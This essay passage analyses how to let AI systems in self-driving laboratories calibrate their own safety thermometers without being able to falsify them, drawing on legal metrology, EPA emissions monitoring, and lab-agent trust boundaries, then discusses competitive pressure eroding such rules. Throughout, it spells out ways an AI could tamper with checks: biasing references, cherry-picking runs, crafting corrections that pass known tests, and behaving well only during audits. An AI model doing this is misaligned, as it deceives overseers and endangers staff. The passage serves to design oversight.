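Scoring the system on accuracy creates a smaller version of the earlier incentive, because the system could raise its score by influencing the technician's result. The technician's standard and records must therefore be out of its reach too. People still have to certify the second system's indium cell from time to time, but they can plan this months ahead, and if there is a spare cell, the furnace can keep running while the other is away.

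## Can a machine calibrate itself without being able to falsify the result?

A second AI system still needs its own robot arm and reference cell, and a technician to repeat some of its work. It may be cheaper to let the furnace correct its own thermometer in a way that prevents the AI system from influencing the result. A narrower rule would then replace the maintenance ban. The furnace could correct its safety thermometer without waiting for anybody, as long as each correction uses a reference the AI system can't influence, follows a procedure it can't alter, and leaves a record it can't erase.

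Without a protected reference, a correction can be false even when every line of the calibration log is true. Suppose a fixed program compares the thermometer with the cell of freezing indium, and the AI system leaves on a nearby heater that keeps the probe 3 °C warmer than the metal. An accurate thermometer then shows 159.6 °C instead of 156.6 °C. The program treats the 3 °C difference as thermometer error and enters a correction of −3 °C.

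A good cell doesn't help if the system can edit the program. Changing the stored freezing point from 156.6 to 153.6 has the same effect as typing in −3. The system can also falsify the result without editing the program if it decides when the program runs. If each comparison has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, a system that runs 20 comparisons and keeps only the highest reading will, on average, leave the thermometer reading about 0.9 °C too low. The schedule therefore has to be protected too, and the calibration has to use every result.

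An erasable record does less harm by itself, because a sound reference and a fixed procedure still produce the right correction. The record is needed when one of them fails. If a technician discovers in June that the reference cell has cracked, nobody can work out from an erased log when the corrections started going wrong or what the real temperatures were.

A furnace that met all three requirements would calibrate itself, but its AI system could only request a calibration, so the rule doesn't depend on the AI system being honest.

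### A reference sealed inside the instrument

Shop scales already work like this. A shopkeeper gains from a scale that reads heavy, so most countries regulate how manufacturers build scales and who may adjust them. This field is called legal metrology, and its international body, OIML, publishes model requirements. The 2006 edition of Recommendation R 76-1 allows a scale to adjust its own span if the adjusting device is inside the scale and, once secured, is practically impossible to influence from outside. In Australia, new types of scale must meet the requirements of the national version, NMI (2015), to be approved.

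In a typical design, a motor lowers a built-in weight onto the sensor, and the electronics reset the scale to show the weight's known value. The shopkeeper can start the process but can't swap the weight or change the stored value. As an exception, OIML allows unsecured adjustment controls on the most accurate class of instrument, mainly laboratory balances. A self-driving laboratory that based a safety limit on such a balance would have to secure it separately.

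The furnace's thermometer could have a sealed capsule of indium around its tip. Each time the chamber warmed past 156.6 °C, the reading would hold steady for some minutes while the indium melted and absorbed the heat. A fixed program in the thermometer would detect this plateau and correct the reading to 156.6 °C. If the furnace heated up from cold every day, drift would have one day to build up instead of 20. The guard band could stay close to 1 °C, and most of the 18 visits a year would be unnecessary.

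The AI system would still control the heater, which gives it some influence over the reference. If it heated the chamber very quickly, the probe would get warmer than the melting indium, and the program would set the thermometer too low. Fast heating also shortens the pause, so the program could ignore any pause of less than, say, five minutes.

A check at a single melting point can't detect an error that grows with temperature. A thermometer that is right at 156.6 °C but has a span 5 per cent too small will read about 2 °C low at 200 °C. Somebody also has to inspect the capsule occasionally, because a faulty one would make every correction wrong. In the earlier example, the furnace lost 28 days a year waiting for repairs. A sealed reference saves only the days lost to faults that a new offset can correct, which excludes a dead probe.

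### Logs instead of seals

Inspectors have traditionally sealed a scale's adjustments with lead and wire. Anyone who corrects the scale has to break the seal, and someone with authority must then fit a new one. OIML also accepts software seals if they make any access evident. One kind uses a counter that goes up whenever someone changes a protected setting. The inspector attaches a record of the current count to the instrument, and a later mismatch shows that someone has changed a setting.

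NIST's Handbook 44, which contains the US rules for commercial measuring devices, likewise accepts physical seals, electronic security or both. The method depends on how people can reach the settings. A scale that nobody can reconfigure remotely needs a physical seal or two counters, one for calibration and one for other settings, according to the training slides *General-Audit Trails-with Scales* (2003). The slides describe two further categories for scales with remote access, one where hardware on the device has to enable the access and one where the access is unrestricted.

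An AI system connected to its thermometer over a network has much the same power as a person with unrestricted remote access. A proposal from the National Conference on Weights and Measures would require the event logger for liquid meters with such access to hold a counter, the setting changed, the date and time, and the new value.

The counter runs from 000 to 999. A person would take a long time to make a thousand changes, but an AI system could do it in seconds. If the counter started again at 000 after 999, the system could bring it back to the number the inspector expected. OIML prevents this by requiring an authorised person to restart a full counter. A log that overwrites its oldest entries has a similar weakness, because many harmless changes would overwrite the record of a false one.

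A log entry like the furnace's −3 records that a correction was made, but not whether it was right, so each entry should include the evidence for the correction, such as the readings during the melting pause. The log should also go straight to a computer that accepts new entries and never deletes old ones. Inspectors have to be able to read it there, which rule-makers can overlook. A commenter in NCWM (2026), a review of the logging rules, points out that one draft code provides for a printed copy but doesn't require it to be available during the inspection.

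### Keeping the raw readings

A log of corrections is more useful if the operator also keeps the uncorrected readings. If the display showed 199 °C after an offset of −3, the raw reading was 202, and anyone who later rejects the offset can recover every original reading. Georgia EPD's *Appendix F* (2013), a state version of the US rules for pollution monitors, requires monitors that adjust themselves to record either the unadjusted reading or the size of the adjustment. Given the adjusted reading, either can be calculated from the other. Storage is no obstacle, since one eight-byte reading a second takes up about 250 megabytes a year.

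An operator who keeps the raw readings can let the machine correct itself immediately and reverse any mistakes later, as the Argo analysts do with their floats. But reversing a correction doesn't undo the harm it has already caused, and it doesn't help if the tampering happens before the readings are recorded. If a robot arm moves the probe to a cooler corner of the chamber, for example, the raw readings are false from the start.

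### Limits on the size and direction of a correction

An operator could let the AI system make small corrections and leave large ones to a technician. The limit has to apply to the total change since the technician's last calibration, because a system that may change the offset by 0.1 °C a day can reach −3 °C in a month.

Even then, the arrangement may not let the furnace run any hotter. If the system may correct the thermometer by up to 1 °C, a false correction could add 1 °C to the error from drift. An operator preparing for the worst case would have to widen the guard band by 1 °C and run the furnace cooler than if the system made no corrections. The arrangement helps only if the operator trusts most of the corrections.

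For the furnace, limiting the direction of corrections would work better. An offset that makes the thermometer read higher can only make the furnace run cooler. The operator could therefore let the system raise the readings at any time, but lower them only as far as the technician's last setting. The system could then immediately correct a thermometer that began to read low, which is the dangerous error. If it began to read high, the furnace would run slightly cool until the technician came. A false correction would waste output but couldn't hide overheating, so this design is safe even without a protected reference. It wouldn't work where errors in both directions are dangerous, as they are in a lander's altitude readings.

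### Proposals and approvals

Under a two-key arrangement, the AI system proposes a correction and someone else approves it. If a technician on call could approve a correction within an hour, and half of the thermometer's faults needed only a new setting, the average delay would fall from five days to about two and a half. The furnace would then lose about 15 days a year instead of 28.

The technician who approves the AI system's proposals needs evidence that doesn't come through that system, such as raw readings from the sealed capsule. Otherwise, the technician can judge only whether the system's explanation sounds plausible. Suppose one proposal in 100 is false, and the technician rejects 80 per cent of the false ones and 5 per cent of the others. At 18 proposals a year, the technician would reject roughly one a year, and about six out of seven rejections would be mistakes. That could discourage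 anyone from rejecting the next proposal.

### Duplicate instruments

A duplicate thermometer lets the furnace keep running while a broken one waits for repair, which none of the other designs can do. It could also let the AI system do repairs, working on one thermometer while the safety check used the other. The repaired thermometer would go back into use once the two readings agreed.

Comparing two thermometers is not a reliable check if the system may maintain both. Suppose they count as agreeing when they are within 1 °C of each other. The system could set thermometer A 1 °C too low, then B 1 °C below A, then A 1 °C below B. A would then read 3 °C too low after passing every comparison. To prevent this, a technician must calibrate one of the thermometers, and the system must never touch it. The operator still has to pay for the technician's visits, but the furnace no longer has to stop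 for most faults.

### Thirty years of self-checking chimneys

US power plants have combined several of these designs since the 1990s. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued the monitoring rules, known as Part 75, in January 1993 and has revised them many times, according to EPA's *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions and Answers* (2025). The rules began with the Acid Rain Program, which requires a plant to hold an allowance for every ton of sulphur dioxide it emits. The plant runs its own monitors, and every ton they miss saves it money. Other emissions trading programmes have since adopted the rules.

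The table gives the main checks on a sulphur dioxide monitor. Looser limits apply to very clean gas.

| Check | How often | Compared with | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error test | Daily | Reference gases at two levels | 2.5% of span; at more than 5%, the data no longer count |
| Linearity check | Every quarter | Reference gases at three levels | 5% of the gas's value |
| Relative accuracy audit | Every six months, or yearly after a result of 7.5% or better | A separate measurement of the chimney gas | 10% |

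The span is roughly the top of the monitor's scale. If the span is 500 parts per million (ppm), 2.5 per cent of it is 12.5 ppm. That is a small error in a reading of 400 ppm but a large one in a reading of 100 ppm, which is one reason to have an audit that measures error relative to actual emissions.

The rules reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Appendix B to Part 75* (2023) tightly control the daily routine. After a successful test, the plant may make routine adjustments that bring the readings as close as practicable to the values on the gas cylinders' labels. A monitor that adjusts itself must record either the unadjusted reading or the size of the adjustment. Each pass validates the data for only 26 hours, so a plant can't keep reporting its readings if it stops testing.

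If a monitor fails, the plant can't report that monitor's readings. It may use a certified backup monitor, as J. J. Keller's copy of the rules on missing data explains. Otherwise, it has to report substitute figures, which the rules generally set higher as the plant loses more data, so a plant can't easily hide pollution by breaking a monitor.

The reference gases are partly outside the plant's control. EPA periodically audits the vendors (EPA, 2023), and a test doesn't count if the gas came from a producer outside the verification programme, unless an independent laboratory has analysed the cylinder. EPA's *Protocol Gas Verification Program and Minimum Competency Requirements for Air Emission Testing* (2011) amended that programme and the competence standards for testers. The data that plants submit also go through thousands of electronic checks for errors and gaps (EPA, 2023).

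In the accuracy audit, testers measure the chimney gas with their own equipment while the monitor measures it too. They make at least nine comparisons and calculate

RA = (|d| + |c|) / R

where d is the average difference between the two, R is the testers' average, and c allows for the scatter in the differences. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) defines relative accuracy this way in a related rule. Suppose the testers find an average of 200 ppm and the monitor 192, with a scatter allowance of 4.6. The relative accuracy is (8 + 4.6)/200, or 6.3 per cent, so the monitor passes and the next audit is a year away. But it reads systematically low, so the plant has to multiply later readings by 200/192, which raises them by about 4 per cent. A monitor that reads high gets no matching reduction. This is the one-way rule again, with the correction going against the party that would gain from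 an error.

Some gaps remain. Plants may make extra adjustments just before a linearity check or an audit if they have documented a technical reason, so the audit may find the monitor in better condition than it was in the month before. An AI system could exploit this by removing a false offset before each technician's visit. Freezing all corrections before a visit to the furnace, or making some visits unannounced, would be safer. Plants must also retest a monitor after turning a physical control to adjust it, but not after a routine correction in software, where an AI system would be most likely to interfere. Finally, plants usually hire their own testers, the arrangement that produced false readings in Gujarat.

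The law also deters people with the threat of prison, which won't work on an AI system. Under the Clean Air Act, anyone who knowingly tampers with a monitor can be imprisoned for up to two years. The threat would still give the people in charge a reason to keep the AI system away from the furnace's thermometer.

A furnace under similar rules would test its thermometer against the sealed indium every day and stop if it missed a test. A technician would bring a separate thermometer twice a year. At $1,000 a visit, that would cost $2,000 a year instead of $18,000.

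### What the laws of physics can check

Part 75 also checks gas flow against the plant's electrical output, a reference that nobody has to supply. Burning more fuel generates more electricity and sends more gas up the chimney, so the ratio of gas flow to electrical output should stay fairly steady. Each quarter, the plant compares this ratio with its value at the last audit. For larger plants, an average deviation of more than 10 or 15 per cent, depending on the method, leads to an investigation or a new audit. The limit is loose, but a plant that wanted to cheat would have to falsify its electrical output as well as its gas flow.

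Some instruments can go further and use physical laws to calibrate themselves. Rejmund and Lemasson (2026), in *Self-Supervised Calibration of Scientific Instruments Using Physical Consistency Constraints*, did this with VAMOS++, an instrument at the French laboratory GANIL that identifies ions, or charged atoms, produced in nuclear collisions. It measures each ion's speed and its ratio of mass to charge, A/q. A gas-filled chamber with ten segments measures the energy, E, but each segment has an unknown gain that can drift. The ion's charge is

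q = E / (u · (γ − 1) · (A/q))

where u is the atomic mass unit, expressed as an energy, and γ depends on the speed. Multiplying A/q by the charge, rounded to the nearest whole number, gives the mass number A. An atom contains a whole number of protons and neutrons, so A should come out close to a whole number too.

Suppose one ion has a charge of 40 and a mass number of 100, and another has a charge of 41 and a mass number of 110. If the energy readings are 5 per cent too high, the charges seem to be 42 and 43, and the mass numbers come out as 105 and 115.4. The first ion looks normal, but the second is impossible because a mass number must be whole. With a wide mixture of ions, very few wrong calibrations can make all the mass numbers come out whole.

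The software starts from a rough guess at the average charge and looks for gains that bring the masses closer to whole numbers. It then uses the resulting charges to improve the gains, and repeats. After each cycle it resets its neural network so that early mistakes don't reinforce themselves. With 10 million ions, this took about six minutes. The typical error in the charge was 0.198, compared with 0.177 for a specialised network trained on labelled data. Starting guesses of 36, 39 and 42 led to gains within 0.5 per cent of each other.

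Because the method used one gain per segment, it couldn't correct errors that depended on where an ion entered the chamber. Comparison with the specialised network revealed these errors near the wires that support the chamber's window and where the window had bent. Rejmund and Lemasson acknowledge that the approach needs an informative physical law and may need a reasonable starting guess. They dealt with natural errors, and an AI system that chose its errors deliberately would be harder to catch.

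The furnace shows why. If it cools overnight to the temperature of the room, its thermometer should agree with one on the wall. In a room at 20 °C, a thermometer with a false offset of −3 would show 17. But the AI system could shrink the span instead, so that the display shows

D = 20 + 0.984 · (T − 20)

This gives 20 °C in the cold furnace and about 199 °C when the chamber is at 202 °C. The heater's power doesn't reveal the error either. It stays proportional to D − 20, so the false readings look just like true readings from a furnace with slightly worse insulation.

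The indium capsule would expose this error, because the metal would seem to melt at 154.4 °C. The system could then look for a correction that was right at 20 °C and 156.6 °C and wrong only at higher temperatures. Every additional test makes such a correction harder to find, but a system that knows all the tests can search for one that passes them. Drift isn't chosen to pass the tests, so checks of physical consistency protect much better against accidents than against tampering. It is safer to combine them with a check that uses separate knowledge, as Google's team did with Willow.

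### What laboratory agents may touch

Under any design, something has to keep the AI system away from the protected parts. The AILA team mostly relied on withholding documentation, and the team with the scanning tunnelling microscope gave its agents a list of permitted controls. *The Agentic AI Kerr Lab* (Leutner, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a stricter barrier. Its AI agents run a Kerr microscope, which uses polarised light to show magnetic patterns, and they create and move skyrmions, magnetic whirls about a thousandth of a millimetre across.

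A "trust boundary" separates the agent from the instruments. A security layer checks every command against a fixed configuration, which limits the values the agent can set, the size of each step, the waiting times and the length of each pulse. The check doesn't use a language model, so the agent can't get around it by arguing. A separate policy determines who may use the measuring instruments.

These limits apply to commands and can't ensure a good result. In one run, a pulse within the limits destroyed the skyrmions, and the agent had to create them again.

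The image analysis is on the agent's side of the boundary. A neural network outlines the skyrmions in each picture, other software filters them by size and shape, and the agent can adapt the processing before and after the network. In one experiment, the agent had to bring a skyrmion's radius to a target value. An agent with these powers could do that by changing the magnetic field, or only appear to do it by changing how the software measures the skyrmion. Leutner and colleagues report no such cheating, and the hardware limits don't depend on the pictures, so the narrow maintenance ban would allow the arrangement. A laboratory that based a safety limit on the pictures would have to move the image analysis behind the boundary.

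The agent currently operates the microscope by replaying a researcher's recorded mouse and keyboard input in the microscope's ordinary software. If that software also contained the calibration settings, the agent might be able to reach them in a few clicks, and the security layer would have to block them explicitly. A direct connection that offered only the permitted commands would be easier to secure.

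### The designs compared

| Design | What it restores | Remaining route to tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed built-in reference | Frequent correction of drift, with few visits | Disturbing the reference from outside, for example by heating too fast; errors away from the reference point |
| Event log | Immediate changes without breaking a seal | A false correction works until somebody reads the log; a flood of entries can hide it |
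| Raw readings kept | Immediate corrections that people can reverse later | Harm before the reversal; moving or disturbing the probe |
| Cap on total correction | Small corrections without a visit | False corrections up to the cap |
| Corrections only in the safe direction | Immediate correction of dangerous drift | Little on the furnace, apart from moving the probe; unsuitable where both directions are dangerous |
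| Proposal and approval | Remote correction within about an hour | Misleading the approver |
| Duplicate instruments | Operation during most repairs | Moving both instruments step by step, if the system may maintain both |
| Daily self-test with independent audits | Most routine calibration | Behaving well only during tests and audits |
| Physical consistency | Continuous calibration without a reference standard | Errors chosen to fit every known law and test |
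| Trust boundary | Freedom to operate equipment within fixed limits | Any measuring software left on the AI system's side |

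## Will competitive pressure lead people to drop the rule?

None of these designs helps if the operator stops using it. A pessimist could argue that operators eventually will, and that the maintenance ban will go the same way. The argument has four premises:

- The ban costs something every day.
- Its benefit is an accident that doesn't happen, so nobody sees it.
- Rivals without the ban run faster.
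- People under pressure make exceptions, and the exceptions accumulate.

If these premises are true, the ban could disappear without anyone deciding to end it. Each is partly true, but some safety rules with the same problem have lasted for generations.

### A visible cost and an invisible benefit

Under the ban, the furnace's operator pays a fee for a scheduled visit but loses five days of production when a thermometer breaks. The temptation to make an exception is strongest when the furnace is cold, the AI system has a correction ready and the technician is still four days away. An operator whose technician can always come within an hour has little to gain from an exception.

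The rule's benefit is harder to see. Suppose the operator lets the AI system do all 18 scheduled calibrations a year, and one in a thousand leads to a $50 million accident. The expected loss is about $900,000 a year, and the operator saves $18,000 in fees. But 91 per cent of operators who did this would have no accident in five years. If the true rate were one in 100,000, the expected loss would be $9,000 a year, and the exception would be worth making. Nearly all of those operators would also have no accident in five years, so an operator can't tell from its own record whether its exception is sensible or reckless.

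### Racing against a rival

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, calculate how far competitors would cut their precautions in a race with one winner. Their model is about teams trying to build the first very powerful AI, but they say it can apply to other races where finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The enmity e is 0 if the team doesn't mind who wins, and 1 if it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

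The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team chooses

s = µ / (e · n)

or complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. The formula balances two effects. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by about ε/µ, and beating a rival is worth s · e. But the cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway.

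The table gives the probability of disaster for some example values, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Example | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

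Enmity between teams raises the risk, and adding teams usually does too. The risk falls when µ is high, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know about capabilities. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks.

For furnaces, µ can be the range of differences between competitors divided by the advantage of dropping the ban. Suppose competing furnaces differ in output by up to 15 per cent for reasons unrelated to the ban. With a five-day response delay, the ban reduces running time by 7.7 per cent and µ is about 2. With a one-hour delay, the reduction is 0.07 per cent and µ is over 200. Shortening the delay therefore weakens the incentive to drop the ban, as well as saving money.

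The table's percentages don't carry over to furnaces. In the model, a winner that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, and the losers get none of the prize, whereas a slower furnace company can still sell its products. The model also leaves out customers, insurers and inspectors. Armstrong and colleagues do suggest that teams could agree to take more care than the equilibrium predicts. Their warning about information applies to information about capabilities, but an operator who could verify that rivals were keeping the ban would probably feel less pressure to drop it.

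### Drifting without a race

Precautions can also weaken when nobody is trying to win anything. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial accidents at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, describes everyday work as movement within three boundaries: bankruptcy, unacceptable workload and the limit of safe performance. Managers try to avoid bankruptcy and staff try to save effort, and both pressures tend to move work towards the safety limit. People try many small variations in how they do a job and keep the cheaper and easier ones.

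Backup protections can hide this drift. When several defences guard against the same accident, skipping one has no immediate effect. The furnace's operator might let the AI system enter an offset because the gas alarm would catch a mistake, while another department postpones testing the alarm because it trusts the thermometer. Rasmussen describes a similar pattern before a ferry capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. People responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers and timetable had each made decisions that contributed to the accident, and none of them could easily see how those decisions combined.

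His evidence comes largely from accidents, including those at Bhopal and Chernobyl. Accident reports can show how workplaces that had accidents drifted from their rules, but not how many workplaces kept to theirs. They are therefore stronger evidence that exceptions can accumulate than that they always do.

Rasmussen doubts that wider margins or safety campaigns are enough. People tend to use up a wider margin, and a campaign works only while it continues. He prefers to make the safety limit visible and let people practise working near it. For the furnace, that could mean displaying how many days have passed since the last independent calibration and reporting the number of exceptions to someone outside production.

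### When the inspectors compete

Competition can also weaken the ban through the people who do the calibration. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed a larger share of cars and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. Calibration laboratories that compete for an operator's business could face the same pressure.

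These results show an association, and theory doesn't predict the same outcome in every market. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes mathematical models in which carmakers cheat more when competition is fiercer. But in a model by Thanassoulis (2022), markets with many small firms are not vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by finding a niche, or if the ethical dilemma provokes an emotional response. A calibration laboratory could make strictness its niche if some customers needed certificates that others would believe.

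### Manufacturers that certify their own work

Government inspectors once checked new shop scales before traders could use them. Under current EU law, a manufacturer with an approved quality system can declare that its scales meet the requirements and apply the legal marks itself. A "notified body" designated by a national government approves the quality system and audits it periodically. It may also visit without warning and test some of the scales.

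This removed an expensive inspection but kept the most important separation, since the shopkeeper still can't adjust a sealed scale. The replacement's weakness is that the manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, much as the polluting plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had long let people at aircraft manufacturers do some certification work on its behalf, and in 2005 it gave the manufacturers more authority. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes FAA investigations which found that some Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator had represented the company's interests instead. In 2015 Boeing settled these and other cases for $12 million, plus up to $24 million more if it failed to improve. Its gross profits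 over roughly the period of the violations exceeded $80 billion, so the initial payment was about 0.015 per cent of them.

Boeing was also under great financial pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo, and tried hard to cut costs and keep the 737 MAX on schedule. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, Lion Air's in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total. The report doesn't prove that delegation was to blame, because the committee's Democratic staff wrote it and the crashes had several causes. But it cites an FAA survey in which 56 per cent of the agency's aircraft certification staff thought there was too much outside influence and that this was affecting safety.

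The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019, and for 787s in 2022. It then returned that authority in stages. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks for some of the aircraft (FAA, 2025). After eight months, the FAA had found comparable production quality in both sets of weeks, and Boeing regained full authority on 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026). The FAA still inspects and audits production. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) links the change to Boeing's efforts to raise output, improve its finances and challenge Airbus.

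An operator could use a similar trial to decide whether to relax the maintenance ban. The AI system and a technician would take turns calibrating the thermometer, and someone else would check their work. But Boeing knew it was on trial, and an AI system might know this too. Good results under close observation are weaker evidence of what will happen later.

### What AI companies promised and did

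In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This resembles the race model, since the precaution now depends on how close rivals are.

Later that year, AI companies did accept significant delays. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic reported that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In September, OpenAI also shelved the planned release of a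 new model, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

These decisions are evidence that competitors sometimes slow down. But OpenAI and Anthropic acted after incidents made the danger obvious, and the August pauses lasted only weeks. A maintenance ban has to stay in place through years in which nothing goes wrong. The companies also chose their own restrictions and could lift them, just as Anthropic was free to withdraw its pledge.

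### Laboratories that build themselves

Some researchers are working towards laboratories that could not operate under the wide ban. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that work out what an experiment needs and then create whatever is missing. The agents build a "digital twin", a simulated copy of the laboratory, and develop procedures in it before refining them on real robots. In one demonstration, they designed a holder for sample vials, 3D-printed it and used a robot arm to install it.

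The agents also worked on RoboChem-Flex, the chemistry platform where a technician has to certify the vials' positions. They used sensor readings to calibrate a model of how liquids move through the tubes. In twelve tests of 5 to 10 minutes each, the model's predictions of when the liquid would pass were accurate to within 1.4 seconds.

The narrow ban would allow this as long as no safety check relied on the model or the sensors. The laboratory's safety layer is a harder case because one agent uses the digital twin to look for hazards and set limits that every physical command must stay within, while the system keeps correcting the twin from new measurements. A wrong correction could therefore loosen the system's own limits. Some protection is separate, since a person can stop the whole experiment and force sensors can stop an arm that hits something unexpected.

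People still supervised the work. For example, an operator had to help determine how deep a needle should go because the cameras couldn't show it. But the agents work too fast for people to inspect everything they do. Bai and colleagues think the case for self-building laboratories is strongest at remote or hazardous sites and in space, where engineers can't go with the equipment. The maintenance ban also does the most harm in those places.

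In *Goal-Driven Autonomous Optical Experimentation via a Self-Recursive Hardware–Software Harness*, Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2026) let agents revise the measuring process as well. The agents tried to match colours seen through augmented-reality glasses, and could change the display software, the measurement protocol and the model that chose the settings. In one example, feedback from a light-measuring instrument reduced the colour error from 19.8 to 1.2 on a standard scale.

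They also derive a limit on the error. If the agents choose the setting that their model predicts will work best, then

error ≤ L + δ + 2ε

where L is the smallest error the hardware allows, δ is the extra error from commands that the software doesn't offer, and ε is the largest error in the model's predictions. Agents that can rewrite their software can reduce δ, so forbidding some of those changes may leave a larger error than the hardware requires.

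However, the colour error is only as reliable as the measurement. An agent in the same system checks that revisions don't disturb calibration or units. Zhu and colleagues also keep reference measurements and a record of each revision, which could help an outsider check the results. Neither project had a maintenance ban to drop, but both show that researchers already see advantages in letting AI systems change their own equipment.

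### What made some rules last

Governments have required seals on commercial scales for more than a century, even though shops compete fiercely. US airlines have had to separate repair from inspection since the 1960s. Many manufacturers also pay for calibration by laboratories accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for testing and calibration. Accreditation covers a laboratory's competence and the unbroken chain of comparisons that connects its reference standards to national or international ones. The car industry's quality standard requires suppliers that send instruments to an outside laboratory to choose one that is accredited or accepted by the customer. A supplier that skips the calibration could lose the contract.

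| Rule | How a breach comes to light | Who insists on the rule | Cost of keeping it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seals on shop scales | A broken seal or changed counter | The law, for every shop | Small | Lasted |
| Separate inspection at airlines | Maintenance records | The law, for every US airline | A second person's time | Lasted |
| Accredited calibration | The customer asks for a certificate | Customers | A fee | Lasted |
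| FAA certificates for new Boeing aircraft | The FAA has to supervise Boeing's representatives | The FAA, which can delegate the work | Inspectors' time and possible delays | Delegated, withdrawn and delegated again |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Largely the company's own judgement of its safeguards | The company itself | Possibly its position in the race | Dropped |

Five cases can't show which of these features matters most, especially as they tend to occur together. One clear advantage of the legal rules for scales and airlines is that they bind every competitor. An airline that skips an inspection may save money, but it can't openly offer cheaper flights on that basis. This undermines the premise that rivals without the rule will run faster.

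Better detection also reduces the penalty needed to deter breaches. Dropping the ban would save the furnace's operator about $300,000 a year in lost production and fees. If an inspector has a 10 per cent chance of discovering the breach each year, the penalty has to be over $3 million to make the breach unprofitable. If a tamper-evident log exposes every breach, a penalty slightly above $300,000 is enough.

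The rules that have lasted are also fairly mild. An airline may use its own employees as inspectors, and a scale may adjust itself against a sealed weight. Regulators kept the separation that mattered most and allowed cheaper ways to achieve it. The maintenance ban would probably be more likely to survive if it were relaxed in the same way, for example by allowing automatic correction against the sealed indium capsule. Requiring a technician for every correction would give operators more reason to ignore the ban.

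### Which machines would keep the ban?

Commercial laboratories have rivals, but some also have demanding customers. A drug company that has to defend its data to a regulator will want proof that the instruments were accurate, which helps to protect task instruments. The same customer has little reason to ask who calibrated the furnace's safety thermometer, since the gas would harm the laboratory's staff and neighbours. Pressure to protect safety instruments would have to come from inspectors, insurers and courts. The cost could be modest if technicians did most repairs remotely. In the earlier example of a $47 million laboratory, it was about $22,000 a year. The narrow ban could therefore last in a well-staffed laboratory, but the wide ban probably wouldn't, because it would prevent too much useful work.

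Competition matters less for a planetary probe like Juno, because letting software heat the camera would not help one operator beat another. The main reason to relax the ban is the science lost under it, and a repair that goes wrong usually harms the mission itself, so giving such a probe more freedom could be a sensible choice rather than the result of a race. Operators of commercial satellites around the Earth do compete, and a satellite that reports a false position can endanger others. Ground radar can check that position independently, which would make a rule against falsifying it easier to enforce.

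Robot manufacturers seem the most likely to drop the ban. They compete on price and speed, many robots have to correct their sensors continuously, and a buyer may not notice when a software update lets the AI system adjust one more sensor. A voluntary ban might last only until a competitor sold a cheaper robot without separate safety sensors. A legal requirement would be more likely to last if it let the AI system calibrate sensors for navigation but kept the safety check on separate, fixed software. Many industrial robots already have protected safety controls that can stop the arm whatever its main program is doing. Safety standards require these controls from all manufacturers, so a company can't easily undercut a rival by leaving them out.
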